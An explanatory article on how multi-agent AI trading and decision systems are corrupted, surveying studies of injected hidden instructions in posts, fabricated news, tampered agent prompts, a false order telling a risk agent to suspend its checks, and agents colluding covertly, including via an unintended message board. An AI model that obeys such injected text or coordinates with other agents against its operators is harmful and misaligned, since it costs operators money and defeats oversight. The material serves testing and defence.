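# Collusion and compromised agents in AI systems that decide together

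## How agents share a decision, and the two ways it can be corrupted

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as software in which more than one AI agent operates and the agents can affect what the others do or know. An agent is a language model, or another learning program, that has a role, receives inputs and sends messages or takes actions. Some of these systems exist to combine the agents' outputs into a single decision. The result of that decision feeds into the next round, and this repeated process is a shared decision loop. The loop can be corrupted when one component is compromised and the others keep trusting it, or when several agents coordinate on something their operator did not want.

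### One trade, from input to order

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trading firm built from language models and includes the full log of one decision, on Apple shares on 19 November 2024. Four analysts started in parallel. The technical analyst retrieved the share prices, which had risen from $220.75 to $228.02 in two weeks, and warned of a possible correction. The news analyst reported tension between the United States and China, and Apple's plans for an AI-powered smart-home device. The social media analyst searched Reddit, found nothing and used sentiment scores from a data vendor instead. The fundamentals analyst, which reads company accounts, listed a gross margin of 46 per cent, a share price of about 38 times earnings and recent share sales by executives.

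Two researchers then argued over these reports. The bull first cited the smart-home device, and the bear countered with competition from Amazon and Google, the high price and the executives' sales. In the design, a facilitator records which side prevailed, and a trader turns the material into a proposal with written reasons. Three risk agents then debate the proposal. On that day, the aggressive one wanted to exploit the momentum, the conservative one wanted to wait for a better price, and the neutral one suggested buying gradually. A fund manager agent makes the final decision, and it approved a Buy.

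The smart-home device first appears in the log as an item in a news feed. The bull agent used it in its argument, the bear agent disputed its prospects but accepted that it existed, the aggressive risk agent cited it, and the fund manager gave Apple's innovation in AI as a reason to buy. Only the analysts called outside data tools, so if the item had been false, the other agents would have argued over it for several rounds without checking the source.

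*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this pipeline to study attacks. Its system reads prices, news and social media posts and issues BUY, SELL or HOLD once a day. The risk manager makes the final decision by approving or changing the trader's proposal. Xiao and colleagues report returns of at least 23 per cent on three stocks, but over only three months. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found flaws in some financial studies, including short, favourable test periods. The pipeline is therefore weak evidence that the agents' decisions make money, though it illustrates well how a decision passes from one agent to the next.

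Other teams have no final decider. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides test environments in which agents allocate software tickets (units of programming work) or arrange hospital patient transfers. The agents discuss skills, preferences and availability in rounds, and then each decides the part of the plan it controls. The team's score is the sum of smaller scores, each of which depends on some of those choices. A bad member can damage the plan without persuading anyone, because its own choice becomes part of the plan without review.

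Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside the laboratory, with coding tools the main exception. Na and colleagues are more alarmed. They point to trading agents that control live funds and to six-figure losses, but they do not say that a team of agents made the decisions behind those losses.

### One bad component

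A compromised component is an agent, data source or tool in the loop whose output is faulty or serves an attacker, while the other agents still trust it. This can happen in three different ways, and the repair depends on which one occurred.

Na and colleagues' "data adversary" can attack the system without access to it, by publishing on the open web. The news analyst reads fabricated articles, or the social media analyst reads posts with hidden instructions, and that analyst then passes on a corrupted report. An engineer who inspects the analyst's instructions will find nothing wrong with them, because the fault is in what the analyst read.

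Tampering with an agent's instructions takes more access, such as an insider's. The tampered agent works for the attacker from the start. For example, a researcher agent argues for the attacker's trade whatever the evidence, or a trader agent inverts the decision that the evidence supports. The operator has to restore the agent, and cleaning the news feed will not help.

An ordinary fault can occur without an attacker, and the Apple log may contain such a fault. When the Reddit search returned nothing, the social media analyst wrote that this could mean a quiet week or a gap in data collection. The analyst used the vendor's scores instead, which were based on counts of one to five a day. The fund manager later cited "overall positive sentiment" as a reason to buy, without either caveat. Engineers who want to cover both malice and accident plan for a Byzantine fault, in which a component may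 send any output, including different false messages to different recipients.

These two cases become harder to tell apart as agents pass messages on. If a tampered agent sends a false report, the agent that receives it is sound but has poisoned input. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes how one compromised agent can corrupt the next in this way, and how hard it is to trace the origin when the agents belong to organisations that keep separate logs. The agent that visibly malfunctions may be several steps away from where the attack entered the system.

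### Agents that coordinate against their task

Two or more agents collude when they coordinate towards an outcome that conflicts with their assigned objective or with the rules of the market they act in. The colluding agents form a coalition.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of collusion should require more than that. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secrecy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, find no universal definition but note that the word usually implies secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, require neither secrecy nor intention. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), they reasoned that the harm occurs with or without them, and they did not want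 to assume that artificial systems have intentions. The 2026 paper accepts much of this but also requires the agents to communicate, explicitly or implicitly.

The forum post *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* illustrates the trouble with using secrecy as a test for collusion. It discusses agents that coordinated through a message board their operators had neither intended nor expected. The security team found the board, ignored it at first, and later switched it off. It is hard to say whether the agents had kept a secret, and a tester gains little from knowing. Leaving secrecy and intention out of the test is more practical, because a tester can observe coordination and damage far more easily than motive.

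Agents can collude explicitly, through direct messages or a central controller, or tacitly, by adapting to each other's behaviour or responding to shared incentives without direct communication. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, which can communicate in very different ways from humans. They also point out that two agents' decisions can match because of a common cause. Two copies of one model may make the same choice in response to the same news without coordinating, and a tester has to rule this out before calling matching decisions collusion.

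Collusion also differs in where it came from. Nakamura and colleagues write what a coalition member pursues as a mixture:

(1 − λ) F_n + λ F_c

F_n is the team's official objective, F_c is the coalition's hidden one, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the hidden one. The agents don't compute λ. An auditor reads one value from the experimenter's instructions and infers another from the agents' messages and actions. Collusion is instructed if the value in the instructions is above zero, and uninstructed if that value is zero but the value inferred from behaviour is above zero. Tests that instruct agents to collude measure how much damage a coalition could do, while tests without those instructions measure whether the models form one by themselves. Hammond and colleagues warn that pricing systems may learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers did not intend it.

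Uninstructed collusion can look harmless. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' environments, agents share out classroom tasks, and two of them have a private channel that the others cannot see. With instructions to collude, one agent proposes steering the others towards the heavy poster work while it plays a prank on the teacher. Without those instructions, an agent claims a poster task for itself and asks what its partner will pick. The second message reads like ordinary teamwork, and only the final allocation shows whether it hurts the team.

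### Why the two failures need different tests

A tester can look for a compromised component by replacing one analyst's input or instructions, rerunning the same days, and checking whether the final decision changes. In a running system, the tester can compare the suspect's output with that of sound agents, but only those that did the same job. A news analyst and a technical analyst read different material and should disagree on some days, and the bull and the bear are designed to disagree.

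When agents collude, there may be no sound reference to compare them with, because the agent most similar to a colluder may be colluding too. Each can also give sensible reasons and stay within its role. Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues more generally, in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, that nobody can predict covert collusion by analysing agents in isolation. Reid and colleagues recommend separating duties, as firms already do with people, so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. In the trading pipeline the trader proposes and the risk manager approves, but this separation provides no check if the two collude.

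Voting has a similar weakness when agents' errors are not independent. Suppose three agents vote yes or no on a purchase, each is wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two agents are wrong together, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If two of the three always vote alike, they decide every vote, and the error rate rises to 10 per cent, the same as for a single agent. If the pair also has a target, meaning a decision it wants the system to reach, it gets that decision every time. Ko and colleagues also worry that colluding agents could outvote an honest minority. Agents can make the same errors without colluding, too. Reid and colleagues note that when an operator runs many instances of one specification, a single flaw appears in all of them.

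A collusion test therefore has to examine the group. The tester opens or closes a channel between agents, gives some of them a shared hidden goal or none, and compares the joint result with the same team's result in normal operation. Reading the messages is not enough, because Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude in text and then often chose innocent actions. They also describe hidden collusion, which would not show up in the conversation.

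### Counting successes and false alarms

Four measures recur in this work. In the table below, the 225 comes from Na and colleagues' experiment, and the other counts are invented.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Cases that the attack turned into the target, among those whose clean decision was not the target | 45 of 225 | 20% |
| Recall | Real cases that the detector flagged | 40 of 50 | 80% |
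| False-alarm rate | Harmless cases that the detector flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| AUROC | Pairs of one real and one harmless case in which the real one scored higher | 46,000 of 50,000 | 0.92 |

The attack success rate is the share of decisions that an attack changes to the attacker's chosen action, counting only those where the clean system chose something else. Na and colleagues ran five assets over 61 trading days, which makes 305 decisions. The clean system already chose SELL on 80 of them, so an attacker who wanted SELL could change only the other 225. If 45 of those flip, the rate is 20 per cent. Dividing by all 305 would understate the attacker's effect at 15 per cent, and counting every SELL under attack, including the 80 that would have occurred anyway, would overstate it at 41 per cent.

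Recall and the false-alarm rate both depend on how sensitive the operator makes the alarm, and neither reflects how rare real cases are. In a loop that makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them corrupt, the detector in the table would catch eight and raise about 500 false alarms. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks cases, regardless of the alarm setting. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC may still work poorly at the low false-alarm rate a busy operator needs.

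### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a component that may send anything to any other component comes from fault-tolerant computing, for which Schroeder de Witt cites the 1982 work of Lamport and colleagues on Byzantine faults. Research on collusion also draws on the economics of cartels, which studies rivals who profit by not competing. Foxabbott and colleagues presented a general formal definition of collusion between learning agents at a 2023 workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They defined it for games where each player sees only part of the situation, and tested three ways of changing such a game to reduce collusion. Hammond and colleagues, who describe those games as toy examples, later listed collusion with miscoordination and conflict as one of three basic failures of multi-agent systems. They are concerned about collusion outside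 markets too, because many proposals for making AI safe have one system check another, and the check is worthless if the two collude. In 2025 they judged most of the research on AI collusion to be speculative or limited to simple settings. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines which measures against human collusion carry over to AI agents.

### The order of work

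Reid and colleagues trace a failure from the conditions that make it likely to the harm that follows. Prevention controls act before the failure, recovery controls limit its effects, and assurance activities check that the controls work. An assessor of a shared decision loop can proceed in much the same order. The assessor first maps the loop: which agents read outside material, who sees whose messages, and who makes the final decision. The assessor then corrupts one component at a time in a test copy and counts the decisions that reach the target. Those counts help the assessor choose an aggregation rule, which is the way separate outputs become one decision, such as a majority vote, an average or a final deciding agent. The next step is to test for collusion, because a rule that withstands one bad agent may fail against two that vote together. After that, the assessor chooses monitors for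 live operation and sets their alarms from measured rates. Finally, the assessor rehearses the repair, settling in advance who may stop the loop, which component to remove, and what checks the system must pass before it trades again.

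## Testing how far one compromised component can move a trade

A test of what one bad component can do has five steps:

1. List every point where an outsider, an insider or a fault could alter what an agent reads, remembers or does.
2. Run the clean system over a fixed period and store every decision.
3. Corrupt one component, leave the rest alone, and run the same period again.
4. Compare the two sets of decisions day by day and compute the attack success rate.
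5. Work out what the changed decisions would have done to the portfolio.

Na and colleagues went through these steps with their trading pipeline, though they covered fewer entry points than an operator would need to.

### Entry points and the clean run

In a trading pipeline, the entry points include the news and social media feeds, the tools that fetch prices, each agent's instructions, the messages between agents, the stored record of the portfolio's holdings, and the connection that places orders. A list of these entry points should also state who could reach each one. Na and colleagues tested the news and social media feeds, the instructions of two roles, and the input to a third. They did not test the price tools or the portfolio record, which other researchers had already attacked.

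The clean run has to use days that the model did not see in training. Otherwise the model may remember what a price did next, and its decisions would be weak evidence of how it trades. Na and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on the first quarter of 2026, which came after its training data ended. The system traded Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple on 61 days. Without an attack, it chose BUY 122 times, HOLD 103 times and SELL 80 times. An attacker who wanted BUY could therefore try to change 183 decisions, and one who wanted SELL could try to change 225. The mix differed a lot between assets. The clean system never chose BUY on Tesla, and it chose SELL on Microsoft on only three days.

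A language model can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes its output most repeatable. It is therefore worth running the clean system at least twice. If 5 per cent of the attackable decisions reach the target in a second clean run and 20 per cent do under attack, the attack accounts for only about 15 of the 20 percentage points. Na and colleagues repeated their attacks but not the clean run, so the lower success rates they report may include some changes that would have happened without an attack.

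### Corrupting one role at a time

Na and colleagues designed five attacks, each aimed at a particular role. Two worked through the web, one by replacing a tenth of the news analyst's articles with invented stories and the other by adding hidden instructions to a tenth of the social media analyst's posts.

The other three attacks need access to the system. One used the tampered researcher described earlier, which argues for the target whatever the evidence, and another used the tampered trader, which inverts the decision. The researchers debated for one round, and Na and colleagues averaged the results over both speaking orders. In the last attack, the risk manager kept its original instructions, but its input opened with a false order to suspend the usual risk checks and favour the target.

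| Corrupted component | What the attacker needs | Success, target SELL | Success, target BUY |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst, invented articles | To publish online | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst, hidden instructions | To publish online | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher, one-sided persuasion | To change its instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader, inverted objective | To change its instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
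| Risk manager, false order | To insert text into its input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

In this table, the attack on the risk manager succeeded significantly more often than any other, and the persuasive researcher succeeded significantly more often than either attack through the web. The results for the remaining three attacks mostly overlap, and the only significant difference among them is that hidden instructions succeeded more often than the hijacked trader when the target was SELL.

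Na and colleagues also repeated the attacks three times on a subset of 50 cases, where a case is one asset on one day. The success rates of the role attacks had a standard deviation of about 7 points across repeats, though the risk manager attack had the highest success rate every time. A tester who sees a difference of 3 or 4 points between two components would need more runs before acting on it.

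The results also varied widely between assets, which the averages don't show. Invented news aimed at SELL changed 56 per cent of the attackable decisions on Tesla but only 10 per cent on Microsoft. The hijacked trader with BUY as the target had a rate of 100 per cent on Microsoft, but that was three days out of three. Percentages based on so few days need to be reported with their counts.

Testing attacks toward both BUY and SELL showed that the system's existing bias also affects the results. The system chose BUY more often than SELL, so BUY attacks could be tested only on days when it had already decided against buying. Both web attacks and the hijacked trader did slightly worse when the target was BUY. The persuasive researcher did better, and Na and colleagues think this is because optimistic arguments suited a system already inclined to buy.

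*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, divides a trading pipeline into the same four roles and uses the same five attacks, this time on six technology stocks. Given this overlap, it is probably an earlier version of the same study rather than an independent replication, although its abstract does not confirm this. The two papers should count as one piece of evidence until someone establishes that separate teams ran them.

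### Why the table does not rank the roles

Na and colleagues warn against concluding that the risk manager is the weakest agent and the trader the strongest, because the attacks differ in more than the role they target. An invented article was mixed in with nine real ones, and it could affect the trade only through an analyst whose report was one of several. The false order went straight into the risk manager's input and specified what to decide. The attack on the trader inverted the clean decision, which left out all the HOLD days, so its rates come from 122 and 80 decisions rather than 225 and 183.

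The risk manager makes the final decision, so no other agent could overrule it after the attack. A weaker attack on it might fail more often, and the same attack might do much less damage if another agent had to approve the result. The experiment still shows that an operator should not let one agent both enforce the safety limits and make the final decision without a further check.

To compare the roles fairly, a tester would have to give each agent the same kind of false instruction, with the same target and on the same days. The tester should store both what each agent passes on and the final decision. The hijacked trader had a low success rate, and Na and colleagues suggest that the intact risk manager may have rejected many of its bad proposals, but they did not isolate this effect. With the stored proposals, a tester could tell whether the trader asked for the wrong trade on most days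 and the risk manager blocked it, or whether the trader rarely asked for it because the attack was weak.

### More poisoned news, only slightly more effect

An operator may want to know how much of the news feed an attacker has to control. Na and colleagues raised the share of poisoned items from 10 to 40 and then 80 per cent, in an attack meant to produce a BUY decision.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
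|---|---|---|---|
| Invented articles | 19.1% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| Hidden instructions in posts | 24.0% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Invented articles changed more decisions as the attacker's share of the news grew, with most of the increase coming by 40 per cent. Hidden instructions became less effective before recovering, and the difference between their effects at 10 and 80 per cent is within the variation between repeated runs. An attacker who wrote 80 per cent of the news still changed less than a third of the decisions, while one who reached the risk manager changed almost all of them. For Microsoft, invented articles worked less well at 80 per cent than at 10, though each rate is based on only 22 decisions.

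Each invented article kept the numerical sentiment score of the real article it replaced, so a very positive story could carry an only mildly positive score. This mismatch may have weakened the invented articles. A false article on the open web would get its own score, so the rates could be too low for an attacker whose articles go through the normal scoring.

The system may also have made little use of the news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a useful check, giving the agents another company's headlines, which did not change any of the study's measures of risk. When a stock had bad news, showing the agents its headlines raised the rate at which they sold it by only 1.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 1.7-point fall to a 4.5-point rise. If swapping headlines does not change a system's trades, its resistance to false headlines is little evidence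 of good defences, and an operator might question giving it news at all.

Other systems react much more strongly. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a single trading agent on 15 American stocks, over about 10,000 decisions. Invented news succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, and attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded 14 per cent. Na and colleagues, by contrast, found hidden instructions slightly more effective than invented news.

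The two studies are hard to compare. Wang and Saxena's agent reads the false text and places the order itself, whereas in Na and colleagues' pipeline an analyst reads the text first and several other agents discuss the result. Wang and Saxena's rate is also higher partly because they count any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, while Na and colleagues count only a change to the attacker's chosen action. Neither study's ranking can replace a test of the operator's own system.

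Wang and Saxena's results also suggest that such a test should vary the wording of the false claim and the action the agent was about to take. The same claim could succeed every time in one wording and never in another, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that an agent can resist it. One kind of false market signal worked 91 per cent of the time when the agent was about to hold and 12 per cent when it was about to buy. Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. Invented facts still succeeded 93 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was no better.

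Few trading systems check the news before acting on it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 academic trading systems. According to Wang and Saxena, none of them both verifies where a news item came from and compares it with other outlets' coverage.

### What a changed decision costs

The success rate counts every changed decision equally, although some cost nothing and others cost a lot. To measure the financial effect, Na and colleagues used a backtest, which replays trading decisions against historical prices. Each simulated portfolio started with $100,000 and traded one asset. A BUY put all the cash into that asset at the day's closing price, and a SELL sold the whole holding. A HOLD changed nothing, and neither did a BUY when the money was already invested or a SELL when it was already in cash.

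They then changed the decision on one day only and compared the final value with that of the clean run. The table averages the BUY and SELL versions of each attack. Negative figures are losses.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Compromised risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
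| Invented articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Hijacked trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The risk manager attack changed twice as many decisions as the persuasive researcher attack but caused a smaller average loss per attempt. The hijacked trader made money on average because a few days with large gains outweighed the rest, though a typical successful attack lost $85. An operator who fixed components in order of attack success rate would start with the risk manager, while one who looked only at mean losses would start with the researcher and might ignore the trader.

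To see how the backtest produces these results, suppose the clean system buys 1,000 shares at $100 on Monday and holds them for the rest of the week. The price is still $100 on Tuesday, when the attacker changes that day's decision.

| Change on Tuesday | What happens next | Clean value on Friday | Attacked value on Friday | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD becomes BUY | The price rises to $110 | $110,000 | $110,000 | $0 |
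| HOLD becomes SELL | The price rises to $110 | $110,000 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
| HOLD becomes SELL | The system buys again on Wednesday at $104, and the price rises to $110 | $110,000 | $105,769 | −$4,231 |
| HOLD becomes SELL | The price falls to $90 | $90,000 | $100,000 | +$10,000 |

All four changes count as successes for the attacker. The first has no effect because there is no cash left to invest. The other three move the same shares into cash, and whether that causes a large loss or avoids one depends on how the price moves afterward. A later BUY can also limit the loss, as in the third row.

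The hijacked trader turns BUY into SELL or SELL into BUY. Under the backtest's rules, either change leaves the portfolio in a different position at the end of the day, unlike the kind of flip in the first row. This probably explains why it is the only attack with a nonzero median. For the other attacks, a median of zero does not mean that most flips were harmless, because the median can also be zero when some flips lose money, others make money, and those with no effect fall in the middle.

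Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, also found that an attack changed an agent's decisions more than its returns. They fed altered news to a single Bitcoin-trading agent every day for 60 days in 2023, and used its responses to improve the attack. The attack could also change part of the agent's context, so it needed more access than a false post does. It changed 26.67 per cent of the decisions, counting changes in any direction, but the agent still returned 22.27 per cent, compared with 23.50 per cent without the attack.

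Liu and colleagues compared their method with three other attacks, which changed between 15 and 21.67 per cent of the decisions. Under all three, the agent earned more than in the clean run, with returns between 39.86 and 52.73 per cent. The comparison covers only 60 decisions, so the gap between the best attack and the runner-up is just three days, and a few lucky trades in one rising asset could account for the higher returns.

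The success rate is still useful because the operator's loss doesn't measure the attacker's profit. Wang and Saxena point out that any change an attacker can cause is worth money to someone who trades ahead of it. A forced sale that happens to save the operator money may still pay the attacker. The test report should include both the success rate and the losses, and list the worst cases separately from the average.

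### Letting one bad day run on

The largest mean loss in Na and colleagues' table is $60, or 0.06 per cent of the portfolio. The losses are this small partly because the calculation holds every other decision fixed. In a real trading loop, one bad trade changes how much cash the system has and what it decides next.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tracks those effects over time. The system it tests trades ten large American stocks by combining a price forecast with a language model's score for the headlines. It is not a team of agents. In each test, the researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways a human reader could not see, and let the system trade to the end of a 14-month period. They ran these tests for each stock and each day with news. One type of alteration stopped the system from matching headlines to the right company,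 and the other made the news look worse to the system than it was.

The clean system returned 19.22 per cent over the 14 months. The first alteration lowered this by 3.67 percentage points on average and the second by 3.18. On a $1 million portfolio, a 3.67-point drop means $36,700 less profit because of one day of bad headlines. The worst case was a fall of 17.7 points. Rizvani and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a drop in annual returns, but they measured the return over all 14 months.

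Several features of the system probably made one day matter so much. It averaged the headline scores over seven days, so the false reading kept affecting the average after that day. The ten stocks shared one pool of cash, so a missed purchase of one stock freed money for another. The change then had up to 14 months to grow. This also made the result depend heavily on timing. The first alteration did the most damage when applied to Tesla on 28 February 2024. The same kind of attack on Nvidia the next day raised the final return by 4.58 points.

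Rizvani and colleagues' system still made a profit after the average attack, so an operator who watched only for losses would have missed the damage.

The choice of model made a large difference. With OpenAI's o3, the first alteration moved the final return by only 0.5 points on average in either direction, compared with 4.46 for FinBERT, a model trained on financial text. But o3 earned 16.8 per cent on unaltered news, while the best financial model earned 19.5 per cent and was among the easiest to mislead. An operator choosing between them would have to weigh o3's lower return in normal trading against the possible loss from an attack on the financial model.

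A tester can calculate both the money lost on a single trade and the money lost to the attack. To find the loss on a trade, the tester changes that one decision and keeps the rest fixed. Finding the loss from the attack means rerunning the system after it, which takes more computing and many repeats so that one lucky day doesn't determine the result.

### False records of the portfolio

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) attacked entry points that require access to the system's internal tools and records. They tested two kinds of trading agent on about 100 American stocks over one month, starting with $5,000. An adaptive agent chose its own tools and actions, while a procedural agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and order placement. Neither was a team that argues before trading, but both kept a record of holdings, as any trading system must. Yan and colleagues changed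 one component at a time. They also name order execution as a point of attack, but they report results only for false data, altered instructions and false records.

| What they corrupted | Adaptive agent's return, clean and attacked | Procedural agent's return, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| News and social media | 11.59% → 5.26% | No matching clean run; 5.83% attacked |
| Instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
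| Stored history of trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

In the last row, the adaptive agent kept seeing a report that it held none of a certain stock, so it bought more each time and its true holding grew. The price happened to rise, so the agent made more money than in the clean run. It also took far more risk, as its largest holding in a single stock reached 63 per cent of the portfolio, up from 39 per cent.

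The false report showed the procedural agent a holding that never shrank, so the agent kept trying to sell it. The system allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply), so these orders built up a large bet against a rising market. The agent lost more than 60 per cent of its money in a month, even though its displayed cash balance was going up.

The two agents received different false reports. One was told that it held nothing and the other that its holding was constant, and either might have failed if given the other's report. The results therefore don't show that false records help adaptive agents and ruin procedural ones. The direction of the market also mattered, since in a falling month the agent that kept buying would have lost money and the one that kept selling might have gained.

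Yan and colleagues also conclude that fixed stages partly protect the procedural agent from false news, because its return stayed close to the clean baseline. This is hard to verify because they do not report a clean run of that agent with news, and its clean returns in their other experiments were below 1 per cent, compared with 5.83 per cent under attack. The agent did hold smaller positions, which would limit the damage from any bad decision.

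In another experiment, compromised versions replaced the tools that fetch prices and news. The agent saw a crash that had not happened and bought shares, then saw a recovery and sold them all. The next day it made its decision believing it still held some of them, although nobody had altered its record of holdings. One false input had led to a second error of a different kind, and an engineer who looked only at the last day would have blamed the agent's memory.

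A test should therefore record more than the return. The size of the largest holding, the number of trades and the total borrowed would all have revealed an attack that the profit did not show. With altered instructions, for example, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47. The tester also needs a holdings record that the agent cannot change, such as the broker's. Yan and colleagues kept such a record, and comparing it with the holdings the agent was working from exposed the fault directly.

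### Losses by agents in use

Deployed agents have lost real money, though the known cases look different from the experiments. Na and colleagues cite three reports. Entry 1003 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, concerns AIXBT, described there as a purported AI trading agent. On 18 March 2025, fraudulent prompts sent through the agent's dashboard allegedly led it to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. The news site The Block reported that the same agent lost about $100,000 after a hacker gained access to its dashboard. These two reports probably describe the same event.

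The third report, from Cointelegraph in 2026, describes an OpenAI employee's agent that accidentally sent $442,000 to someone who had asked for money. Na and colleagues attribute this to an unguarded action, not an attack.

In all of these cases, the money left through a transfer rather than a bad trade, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how often a pipeline like Na and colleagues' would fail in use. They do add two entry points to the list: the dashboard people use to control the agent, and the agent's permission to send funds elsewhere. A test that checks only BUY, SELL and HOLD decisions would miss both.

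### What a backtest leaves out

Na and colleagues' backtest leaves out trading fees and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price it gets. Yan and colleagues also leave out both. Rizvani and colleagues include them, so the losses they report are closer to what an investor would have lost, though they still come from a simulation.

These omissions can be larger than the measured effects. If each order cost 0.05 per cent of its value, an extra sale and repurchase of a $100,000 position would cost about $100. That is more than the mean effect of any attack in Na and colleagues' table, and enough to turn the hijacked trader's average gain into a loss whenever a flip causes an extra sale and repurchase. An attack that makes an agent trade eight times as often would look much worse with fees included. Na and colleagues accept that their loss estimates could change,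 but argue that the comparison between attacks still holds because they tested all of them under the same rules. That argument is less convincing for attacks that cause very different amounts of trading.

Their five assets are also easy to trade and receive a lot of press coverage. For a small company, a single false article could be most of the day's news, and a large order could move the share price by itself.

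The biggest omission in a backtest is the market's reaction, because historical prices stay the same whatever the agent does or the attacker publishes. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena recall that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. A backtest that inserted the same false report into an ordinary trading day would show the agent selling at a normal price.

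The effect could be greater when many agents read the same feed and respond in the same way. Wang and Saxena's agent committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power after each false item, and they worry that one post could push many such portfolios into the same trade at once. Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. But Wang and Saxena tested one agent at a time against fixed prices, so the size of a combined move is unknown. A tester can repeat the backtest with several assumed price moves after the false report and state the loss under each.

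## Choosing how the agents' outputs are combined

A false report changes the trade only if it still has influence after the agents' outputs are combined into one decision. Na and colleagues compared four ways of combining them. They reduced their pipeline to three analysts, covering market prices, social media and news, and varied only how the reports were handled.

| Design | How the decision forms | What happens to one false report |
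|---|---|---|
| Central decider | One agent reads all three reports and decides | It arrives complete, next to two sound reports, and the decider judges how much weight it deserves |
| Chain | The agents work in sequence, each reading what came before | Later agents can correct it, but they can also repeat it as fact |
| Peer revision, then averaging | Each analyst rewrites its report after reading the other two, and the system averages the results | The sound reports may dilute it, or it may spread into them |
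| Majority vote | Each analyst votes BUY, SELL or HOLD, and two matching votes win | Only a single vote remains of it, which needs a second vote to win |

Voting discards the analysts' reasons, a drawback the table doesn't show. If only one analyst has noticed that a company's accounts look fraudulent, the other two can outvote it without seeing the evidence.

### How many sound agents it takes

Suppose f voters are faulty and all vote for the target. If the other voters all agree on something else, they need f + 1 votes to win, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 members. A group of three can outvote one faulty member, and a group of five can outvote two. This assumes an honest counter that receives every vote and counts it once.

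Without such a counter, the agents must send their votes to each other, and a faulty one can tell one agent BUY and another SELL. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), showed that in this situation the loyal participants are guaranteed to agree only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. Tolerating f faulty participants therefore takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total.

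Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three participants are too few to guarantee agreement when one is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who compare what they heard. Lieutenant 1 received "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, the lieutenants must still do the same thing, but obeying would make one attack and the other retreat. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so it cannot use any rule to tell them apart.

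The proof applies when messages are unsigned, always arrive, and come from a sender the recipient can identify. If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 1 can ask to see the signed order, and the two-thirds requirement no longer applies.

In a trading system that one firm runs on its own servers, an ordinary program can count the votes, so the system needs 2f + 1 agents. Agents from several companies with no vote counter they all trust would need either signatures or 3f + 1 agents.

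*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) justifies majority voting with 2f + 1 agents by treating a model's errors like crashes, as incorrect but not adversarial. The analogy is loose, since a crashed component stops answering while a mistaken model casts a wrong vote. An operator who expects attackers can't rely on this justification. Neither bound guarantees a correct decision, since three analyst agents that read the same false article can agree on a bad trade.

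### Working the vote by hand

The 2f + 1 rule works only if the sound voters agree, and analysts that read different material often disagree. To see how much this matters, suppose each sound analyst votes for the target with probability 0.25, independently of the others, and nobody persuades the analysts before they vote.

With three sound voters, the target wins when at least two choose it:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

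If one voter is compromised and always chooses the target, it needs only one of the other two:

1 − 0.75² = 43.8%

With five voters, the compromised one needs two of the other four:

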